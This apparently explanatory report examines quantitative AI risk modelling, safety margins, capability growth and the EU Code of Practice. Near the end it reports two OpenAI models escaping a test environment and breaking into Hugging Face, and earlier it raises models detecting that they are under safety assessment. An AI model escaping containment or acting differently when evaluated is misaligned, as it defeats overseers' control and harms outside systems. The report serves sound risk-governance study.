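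Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference level of $1 billion a year. To get below it, a company would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would cause. Vetting appears to do this easily only because the researchers assume that it prevents 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 91% of the harm from the most skilled. Nobody has measured either percentage, and the researchers treat both as targets for auditors to check. They draw a firm conclusion only about unrestricted public access, where the estimated harm exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of baselines.

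### Where the formula lacks data

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times to estimate the number of attempts from experience. Nobody has observed how often would-be attackers complete every stage, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Analysts can use crime surveys to correct a wrong estimate about phishing, but they have no comparable record for biological attacks.

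The researchers divide such an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply together the chances of success at each stage. AI models have so far helped most with information, while several later stages require materials and practical laboratory skill. If planning already succeeds 80% of the time, a model that made it certain would raise the overall chance of success by only a quarter. But if only 1 attacker in 100 gets through a later stage, help with that stage could raise the overall chance many times over. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, so they provide little evidence about the stages where help would matter most.

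The few broader studies are hard to interpret. In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams that used a language model did not produce significantly more viable attack plans than teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers found Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. They think expert estimates for each of the hard stages are still missing. A consortium led by FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI law.

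They do not use expected harm for automated AI research either, because nothing like it has happened before. Instead, they propose a threshold of five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months. By their calculation, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the usual rate. They chose the least demanding of the leading companies' thresholds so that all the companies could accept it, but it would also give a later warning than the others.

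### Experts' estimates and a language model's

The formula and much of the method come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that also rates AI companies' risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could draw in new criminals as well as speed up existing ones. They also break each attack into steps and estimate the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one has.

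Researchers connect these chances to AI using tests of hacking ability. They show an expert a task from a test and ask how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step if this were the hardest task the group's AI model could reliably solve. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that converts test results into risk estimates. In principle, the curve should also work for models that do not exist yet.

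Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, which could require up to 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) then led the experts in an online discussion of their answers, which the experts afterward revised privately. This procedure is a form of the Delphi method, which engineers also use to obtain estimates for nuclear plants.

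The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The estimates also varied more as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so the method's results are least certain for the most advanced models, where companies need them most.

Nine experts could not produce the thousands of estimates required for all nine scenarios, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that people had also assessed, Claude's probabilities were close to theirs, but it often gave lower quantities and was more confident. In the risk models, the best AI of the time increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

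The workshop's participants disagreed about using a language model in this way. A model is cheap to use, and few experts understand both AI and a particular danger. But Jackson and colleagues warn that using an AI model to estimate the dangers of AI can be circular, especially if later models can detect that they are part of a safety assessment.

SaferAI's researchers tested one of their safeguards by secretly changing 3 of 12 baseline probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and figures about ordinary hacking, for which there are records. It doesn't show whether experts can predict the effect of a future AI model.

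The curves can also go out of date quickly. One of the two tests behind them was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of them in 2025, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the best result at about 93% and rejected the test as too easy. SaferAI's curve for that test is now of little use for distinguishing stronger models.

### Predictions that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory, or on personal judgement. For extinction from AI, there are no comparable past events and no such theory, so forecasters can rely only on judgement. People who are good at forecasting elections may not be good at forecasting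 unprecedented catastrophes, and nobody has a way to find out. This criticism applies strongly to estimates for biological attacks and much less to those for phishing, which can be roughly checked against surveys of victims.

The workshop's participants faced the same problem. A model of catastrophic risk is meant to help prevent catastrophes, but nobody can show that it is accurate until some have happened.

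Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the first difficulty in estimating harm from AI is identifying the possible harms. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what it looks like and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody has thought of some of the possible harms, so analysts cannot assign probabilities to them. SaferAI's researchers, for example, chose their nine scenarios from the 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method they counted, which include only combinations that fit existing categories.

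Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy from insurance. Under an American terrorism insurance programme, the government gives insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack and asks what they would have to pay. A recent account described a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the time of day and the wind direction. The researchers want teams to write similar accounts of AI disasters, and independent insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating the exercise would gradually lengthen the list of known dangers. It could also calm exaggerated fears, since the underwriters would give a low probability to a story whose details were implausible. But the researchers accept that some dangers would still be missing, and nobody could tell how many.

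In defence of modelling, Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words. Almost any outcome fits a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage clearly fails if the yearly totals barely change. They also think that publishing numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. Testing predictions against outcomes in this way requires yearly totals, so it works much better for common crimes than for rare disasters.

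Jackson and colleagues suggest checking a risk model in parts. Researchers could ask novices to attempt one step of an attack with and without an AI model, then compare the results with the experts' estimate for that step. Analysts could also build several risk models on different assumptions. If all of them rank the same protective measure first, a company has good reason to start with that measure, even if the models' total risk estimates differ widely. Apostolakis defended reactor risk assessments in much the same way.

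As with reactors, a ranking isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead. The workshop's participants recognised that a risk model that covers only some of the ways harm could happen may give only a lower bound on the total, but a company needs an upper bound to show that it is below a limit.

### Legal limits on severity

Lawmakers have so far avoided the problem by setting numerical thresholds for the severity of harm but not for its probability. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, these losses must come from a single incident.

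Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, a common rule requires the operator to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

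An AI company in California must decide for itself what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Killing 100 people meets the legal definition of a catastrophe whether the chance of it is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. Anterola and colleagues note that the state can penalise developers for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, but not for exceeding an industry-wide risk limit.

A limit on severity can also identify different dangers than a limit on expected harm. Most of the $67.9 billion in the cyber estimate comes from losses between about $10,000 and $550,000, none of which comes close to the legal definition. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a single $1 billion attack adds only $1 million to the expected annual harm, but such an attack is the kind of event the laws address. Anterola and colleagues therefore use the $1 billion from California's law only as a rough reference for their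 yearly totals.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if a company could estimate the risk perfectly, it would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Regulators have set very different limits for more familiar dangers. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The first figure came from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the second from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

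The choice of unit involves a similar judgement. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people equals one certain death when harm is measured in expected deaths. Many regulators treat the two differently and set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

Someone also has to choose the baseline against which to measure a model's added harm. Suppose five companies release equally capable models, which together add $20 million of expected harm a year. If criminals could switch freely between the models, each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would not reduce the harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do the same.

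Benefits are also hard to weigh. Shipping regulators have adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using companies' revenue to measure the benefits. Much of AI's benefit may come from scientific discoveries that never appear in anyone's revenue.

Critics object that how much risk is acceptable is a political choice, which neither engineers nor companies are entitled to make for everyone else. Koessler and colleagues largely agree, and consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limits. But they point out that companies already make this choice implicitly each time they release a model. Publishing a numerical limit would at least let the public dispute it.

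Governments would then need someone to check the companies' estimates. The workshop's participants considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares independently built models in its reports. They also noted that governments have pressured the panel and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. AI companies and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates.

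## Whether unknown and changing failure rates favour fixed margins

Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to show that it is below a limit. One response is to give up on failure probabilities and rely on fixed safety margins. The argument for doing so runs like this:

1. Nobody knows how often AI systems will fail in each possible way, or how badly.
2. The failure rates change after release.
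3. A reliability target works only if engineers know the failure rates and they stay the same.
4. A safety margin works without that knowledge.
5. Developers should therefore base release decisions on fixed margins.

Doorn and Hansson make this argument for engineering, where they want safety factors used for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. But they don't conclude that safety factors should replace probability estimates, because they think the two methods complement each other.

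Hansson had earlier compared a gambler at a roulette wheel, who knows the odds, with someone choosing between two dinner parties, who doesn't. Engineers with a new design are usually more like the dinner guest. They may know the failure rates of familiar parts, but not the chance of an unexpected failure in complex new software or how people will react to the design. Drivers of cars with better brakes, for instance, have driven faster or braked later. People who come to trust an AI model may similarly stop checking its work, and tests before release would not show how many will do so.

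### Estimating with an unknown distribution

Developers can estimate how often AI systems fail when the failures are common enough to count. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers, for example, refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, rightly or wrongly. That is 500 requests in a million, and counting 500 events is enough to estimate a rate to within about 9%. The argument that unknown failure rates favour fixed margins is about rare and severe failures, which developers cannot count in this way.

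A developer can use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the rate of a rare failure without knowing the distribution. The rule requires only that the tests are independent and resemble later use. Changes after release can mean that the tests no longer resemble later use, so they are a bigger obstacle to this method than not knowing the distribution.

A developer can also include ignorance in the estimate. Take the two steel bars that both had a safety factor of 2 but very different failure probabilities, about 4 in a million with 10% scatter and 7 in 100 with 30% scatter. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the scatter is 10% and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 30%. The failure probability is then

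0.99 × 0.000004 + 0.01 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0007

or about 7 in 10,000. The small doubt raises the estimate more than 170-fold. Not knowing the distribution has made the estimate much higher, but the engineer still has one. Its weakness is that it depends almost entirely on the 1%, which is a judgement.

### What a margin takes for granted

A designer who doesn't know the failure distribution can still apply a safety factor, but cannot know how much protection it gives. Suppose an engineer knows only the average strength of a batch of bars and that the standard deviation is 10% of that average. A batch would fit this description if 1 bar in 101 had no strength at all and each of the others were 1% stronger than average. No safety factor would bring that batch's failure probability below about 1%.

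Engineers don't worry about such batches because they have tested a great deal of steel. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* describes the multipliers in civil engineering as "time-tested" and gives a similar example from toxicology, where scientists divide a result from mice by a safety factor to get a reasonable estimate for humans. It also notes that decision theorists have traditionally been mildly suspicious of such rules of thumb. These rules are based on accumulated experience, so people can use them without knowing the distribution. When Anthropic chose its sixfold buffer, no developer had comparable experience.

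A margin also needs a meaningful scale for measuring the distance to failure. METR's time horizon is one of the few candidates for AI, but by May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR added much longer tasks and others that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

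The gap between two models can look quite different on another scale, the time a model saves a researcher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold improvement. This was a pilot with a single task, but time saved may be more relevant to automated research than the length of task a model can do alone.

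Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a much larger discrepancy. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A model that appears to handle 66-hour tasks would manage only 2-hour tasks at OpenAI. Naam takes this as evidence that the forecasts are badly wrong. The right scale for a safety margin depends on the danger. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, much as METR's software can check most of its test tasks, so the longer figures may be more relevant to cyberattacks. Research inside a company is messier, so the shorter figures may be closer to the truth there.

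Attackers weaken the case for margins further because they look for the weakest point. Wind hits a city's beams regardless of their strength, so most beams with a good margin will survive most storms. If a developer's safeguards have a red-team margin of 5 in nine fields and 0.5 in a tenth, the average is above 4.5, but an attacker who can do damage in any of the ten will choose the tenth. Attackers also make failure probabilities misleading, but margins have the advantage that a developer can set them against the most capable attacker it expects without guessing how many attackers there are.

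### Lifeboats and the Bayesian reply

Hansson uses the example of an "unsinkable" ship to defend protections that a risk analysis finds unnecessary. An analyst calculates that the ship is extremely unlikely to sink and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

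A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, can reach the same conclusion by including the chance of a mistake. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of sinking at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the analyst's figure. If the lifeboats cost $1 billion per life saved before, they now cost about $100,000, and the ship should have them. Nobody can measure the 1 in 1,000, but an analyst would need extraordinary confidence in the original calculation to leave the lifeboats out.

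Bayesians also point out that a company cannot avoid probabilities by using a margin, because every release decision implies one. Suppose a company values the benefits of a release at $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If p is the chance that the release causes the catastrophe, going ahead makes sense only if

p × $10 trillion < $1 billion

so p must be below 1 in 10,000. A company that checks only its safety margin and then releases the model has acted as if it believed this. Freudenthal took a similar view of structures. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, he called the probability of failure the only rational quantitative measure of safety.

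This reply is correct but limited. It is a good way to expose a release that nobody could defend, and it shows a company what it would have to believe, but it doesn't help the company find out whether that belief is true. Engineers who favour probabilities add other protections for much the same reason. Vrouwenvelder writes that a Bayesian approach should in principle cover every uncertainty, but acknowledges that in practice engineers also design structures to be robust. Ditlevsen proposes a principle of prudence for choosing among probabilistic codes.

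### Choosing without a single probability

Decision theorists call a problem deeply uncertain when people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or even the right model. Aven and Zio (2011) write that engineers have based risk assessment on probabilities for more than 30 years, but that a purely probabilistic approach is open to challenge. The alternatives they list include imprecise probability, in which an analyst gives a range instead of one number.

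To see how a range can guide a decision, suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that the chance of a public release causing one lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A public release would bring $1 billion in benefits. A release to vetted users would bring $300 million and cut the chance of catastrophe to a fiftieth. The expected results are:

| Decision | If the chance is 1 in 100,000 | If the chance is 1 in 100 |
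|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +$990 million | −$9 billion |
| Release to vetted users | +$300 million | +$100 million |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 |

A cautious company would choose the option with the best worst case, which is the release to vetted users. A company could also minimise its largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what it gets and the best it could have had. The largest possible regret is $9.1 billion for the public release, $990 million for no release and about $690 million for the release to vetted users. Both rules therefore favour the release to vetted users, and neither requires the company to estimate where in the range the true probability lies.

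The company still has to choose the range by judgement, and the pessimistic end has the same function as a safety margin. If the chance could be as high as 1 in 50, releasing the model to vetted users would lose $100 million in the worst case. A company that looks only at worst cases would then not release it at all, while one that minimises regret would still release it to vetted users.

Unknown failure rates are a good reason to distrust a precise failure probability and to prefer decisions that hold up under many assumptions. Using a safety margin can be such a decision, but not knowing the failure rates gives no reason to think that a margin of any particular size is large enough.

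### How a released model becomes more capable

Anyone arguing for margins also has to account for change, because other people can find better ways to use a model even if the company leaves its files untouched. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better prompts, access to a web browser, and software that picks the best of several answers. They expressed each improvement as the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect.

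Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When an improvement required further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A fivefold improvement would have reduced Anthropic's sixfold buffer to 1.2, and a twentyfold improvement would have exceeded the buffer more than threefold. These figures come from early models. Developers now apply many such techniques before release, so later users may have less to gain.

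More recent evidence concerns the computing that a model uses for each answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They measured computing in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
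|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains from more computing were small in medicine and on the two software tests, where evaluators already allow a lot of it. On a separate set of hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the researchers could not tell how good they would eventually become. Newer models also reached higher scores with large amounts of computing. A test with a fixed computing limit may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

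Repeated attempts raised the average score on all five tests in the table, by factors ranging from 1.11 in mathematics to 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, the factor was 2.03 when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 1.39 when they didn't. This matters for misuse because a hacker gets that kind of feedback from the target computer, while a novice trying to make a pathogen often doesn't.

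Some AI systems also change while people use them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys methods that let a model, or the software around it, accumulate information during use and behave differently afterwards. One method updates parts of the model itself as it reads a long text. A month after release, such a system may differ from the version the company tested.

A margin can change even when the model and its users stay the same, because evaluators improve their measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using more tasks and new testing software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, which would have reduced a developer's margin of 2 to about 1.3. The estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

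Developers don't always explain how they allow for later improvements in their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 25% for this. The reviewers praised it for considering that automated AI research might produce unexpected improvements, but wanted more detail on how its assessments accounted for them. They also wanted it to address models that improve by using more computing power per answer.

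### How long a margin lasts

Developers also release new models, and capabilities rise much more steadily from one model to the next than within an existing model. This growth determines how soon the next model will cross a threshold. It doesn't by itself make an existing model more dangerous, but it can weaken its safeguards, since attackers can use a newer model to look for jailbreaks.

If capability on some scale doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. A margin of factor m is used up when that growth equals m, so it lasts

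t = T × log₂(m)

With a doubling time of four months, a fourfold margin lasts two doublings, or eight months. Doubling it to an eightfold margin adds only four more months.

The doubling time depends on the period. METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, every 131 days if it counted only models since 2023, and every 89 days if it counted only those since 2024. Margins would last for the following numbers of months:

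| Doubling time | Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 6.4 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| 131 days | 4.3 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| 89 days | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.7 |

Individual models show the same pace. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had a time horizon of 101 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of 320 minutes. That is a 3.2-fold increase in six months, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. The largest average gain that McFadyen and colleagues got from repeated attempts with an unchanged model was 1.71-fold. The two figures can't be compared exactly because they are on different scales, but an unchanged model can improve as soon as somebody tries the new method, whereas growth between models takes months.

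Forecasts of the doubling time have needed frequent revision. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026, Cotra put the chance of a time horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year at about one in five, which looked much too low by March. Any company that had sized its margin by that forecast would have had to replace the margin within weeks.

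The initial margin is even less certain than the rate at which it shrinks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the estimates of human time were consistently off by as much as people differ from one another, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, a margin of 4 would be only about 1.7. With a four-month doubling time, it would last just over three months instead of eight.

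Progress may also be speeding up. If its pace has roughly doubled, as METR estimates, a margin that would have lasted eight months would last about four. Mowshowitz reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, which would make the same margin last from under three months to just over six.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next. As an extreme case, suppose one doubling takes four months, the next takes two, the next takes one, and so on. The total for any number of doublings is less than

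4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 months

so even a margin of a million would be gone within eight months. Nobody has observed growth like this, and Naam argues from OpenAI's figures that the length of real tasks its models could do grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. But a developer who uses the formula with a constant T is assuming that compounding will not happen.

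### When the number of uses grows

Failure probabilities have a similar problem. If a model fails seriously once in 10 million uses, it will fail once every ten days at a million uses a day and 100 times a day at a billion. The harm grows a thousandfold even though the model still meets the same limit per use.

A developer can avoid this by setting a limit per year instead of per use. But if it wants no more than one failure a year at a billion uses a day, the probability per use has to stay below 1 in 365 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take more than a trillion tests without a failure.

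Volume affects margins too, because a thousand times as many uses gives a thousand times as many chances of an extreme one. How much more margin the developer needs depends on how quickly cases become rarer as they get more extreme. If they follow a bell curve, going from 1 failure in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion takes only about 22% more distance from the average. If their frequency falls with the square of their size, as it might when a few determined users put in far more effort than the rest, it takes about 32 times the distance. A developer who doesn't know which is closer to the truth can't tell whether a margin that was adequate for a small launch will be adequate for a billion uses.

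### Keeping an assessment up to date

Margins and probability estimates both go out of date, so a developer needs a way to renew them, such as giving each assessment an expiry date. At METR's three doubling times, a fourfold margin lasts between 5.8 and 12.9 months, so a cautious developer would let the assessment expire after five months. With an expiry date, nobody has to notice a problem before the assessment is renewed. This works best against steady growth and does little about a new technique that appears the day after the test.

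Retesting triggers handle sudden changes better. A developer could repeat its tests whenever it gives the model a new tool, lets customers fine-tune it, allows much more computing per answer, or sees use rise tenfold. But it can only set triggers for changes it can see, and users may connect the model to new software without telling the developer.

Staged release limits the damage while the developer learns. After N uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3/N. If the next stage has k times as many uses as all the earlier ones together, the developer should be prepared for up to

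kN × 3/N = 3k

failures. With a tenfold increase, that is 30. If each stage has only as many uses as everything before it, the figure is 3, and it takes ten such stages to increase the total a thousandfold. That may be acceptable for failures that embarrass a company or waste users' time. When a single failure could kill thousands of people, three are far too many, and a staged release has to rely on other evidence that the model is safe.

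Monitoring can catch a rising failure rate if people recognise the failures. For the model that fails about once every ten days, the developer could investigate whenever it sees at least four failures in a ten-day period. At the old rate, this would happen by chance in only about 2% of periods. If the rate rose tenfold, it would happen in 99% of them. Monitoring gives failure probabilities an advantage over margins, because use after release supplies data that can correct the estimate, while a margin against a catastrophe gets such a correction only after the catastrophe has happened.

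Developers may not see the failures. Ziosi and colleagues divide the relevant information into where people have installed a model, how they use the applications built on it, and what harm results. Companies disclose little about the first two, and most reporting of harm is voluntary and follows no common standard. The European Union's code of practice requires monitoring after release, but the researchers still consider linking these kinds of data an unsolved problem.

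Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a developer can retest one after release but can't recall the files if the result is bad. Davidson and colleagues observe that a wide range of people could enhance a capable model. The margin at release must therefore cover every improvement anyone makes while the files are in circulation. The developer of a hosted model can accept a smaller margin, provided it renews the assessment and is willing to withdraw the model if the margin runs out.

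## Rules and safety cases that combine margins with estimates

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI sets out how the makers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must estimate the probability and severity of each serious danger from a model, then apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must explain that decision to the EU's AI Office and regularly renew both the estimate and the margin.

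Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed, while Meta refused, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks companies have a strong legal incentive to sign, because regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies can choose another route, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, but they still have to comply with the Act.

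### A safety margin of no particular size

The estimate can be in words or numbers, and the Code's examples range from a one-word score such as "moderate" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. One developer could comply by calling a catastrophe "unlikely" and another by estimating its probability at 1–2%, but the AI Office could compare only the second estimate with a numerical limit.

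Before applying a margin, developers define risk tiers, which are the same as capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them, so that developers can always measure the distance to the next tier. The margin must account for later improvements, weak elicitation, defeated safeguards and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer whose last few forecasts were all too low should therefore leave more room next time.

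The Code does not say how large the margin should be. It must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for its purpose. Suppose one developer allows a factor of 1.5 for weak elicitation and 1.7 for later improvements, while another allows 1.1 for each:

- first developer: 1.5 × 1.7 ≈ 2.6
- second developer: 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.2

A model with half the dangerous level of ability has a safety factor of 2. The second developer would accept that factor and the first would not, but both could call their margin appropriate.

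CSET points out that developers also choose how much risk is acceptable, although they must define their tiers in advance, which makes the tiers harder to relax just before a release. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) objects that the Code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into effective risk management. But any fixed number would have been hard to defend, as Anthropic found with its sixfold buffer.

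The Code is more specific about reporting and renewal. Before release, a developer must give the AI Office a report that describes the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the report's reasoning would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gets new tools or more computing per answer, or if there is a serious incident or near miss. Better test methods can also require an update. For its most capable models, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. These rules combine an expiry date with retesting triggers. Six months is probably short enough for an unchanged model, since the fastest growth comes with new models, which need their own reports.

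The AI Office gets these reports unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The public sees much less, because developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. CSET criticises this for limiting outside scrutiny.

### How OpenAI sets its margin

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it follows the Code. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no number. As an example of such a margin, it says it has treated models, including ChatGPT agent, as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

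The size of such a margin depends on how good the tests are. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50% and a model scores 40%. If the tests could have missed up to 12 points of ability, the model's true score could be 52%, and the developer has to treat the threshold as crossed. If better tests could have missed only 5 points, the developer does not have to do so. A developer therefore has to be more cautious when it knows less, which a fixed margin does not ensure. But OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment", and a developer that is overconfident about its tests will leave too small a margin.

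The framework has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for that danger too, but OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory. The full version of the framework, which is not public, may include tiers for manipulation. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also leave a gap of no fixed size, so outsiders have few figures for comparing the signatories' margins.

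### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most powerful models got additional questions about the Act's article on their risk-assessment duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Because the office receives reports from every signatory, it could compare their margins and tell a company that its margin is too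 small. Over time, such decisions would clarify what counts as "appropriate".

Some European politicians want the office to be more active. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Under the Code, a serious incident like this is also a reason to update the report on the model and on any similar model.

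### Claims, arguments and evidence

Developers who follow the Code have to justify each release in detail, and a safety case is one way to organise that justification. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough, defined as not posing an unacceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues' calculation for safeguards against misuse was part of a safety case.

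A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, the claim might be that an airliner's wings will hold in service, and the evidence might be that engineers loaded one wing to 1.5 times its limit load and it did not break. The argument, which is needed to extend that one result to wings in service, is that the factory builds every wing like the one in the test and that the limit load is about the greatest load the aircraft will meet.

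The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a template for AI models that might help with cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024). It uses an inability argument, which means that the model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, whether or not its safeguards work. Such an argument could have five steps:

1. The developer has identified the main ways the model could contribute to a serious attack.
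2. A model that could do so would pass the developer's test tasks.
3. The testers drew out the model's best performance.
4. The model failed the tasks, and the testers scored it correctly.
5. New tools and techniques will not make the model capable enough before the next assessment.

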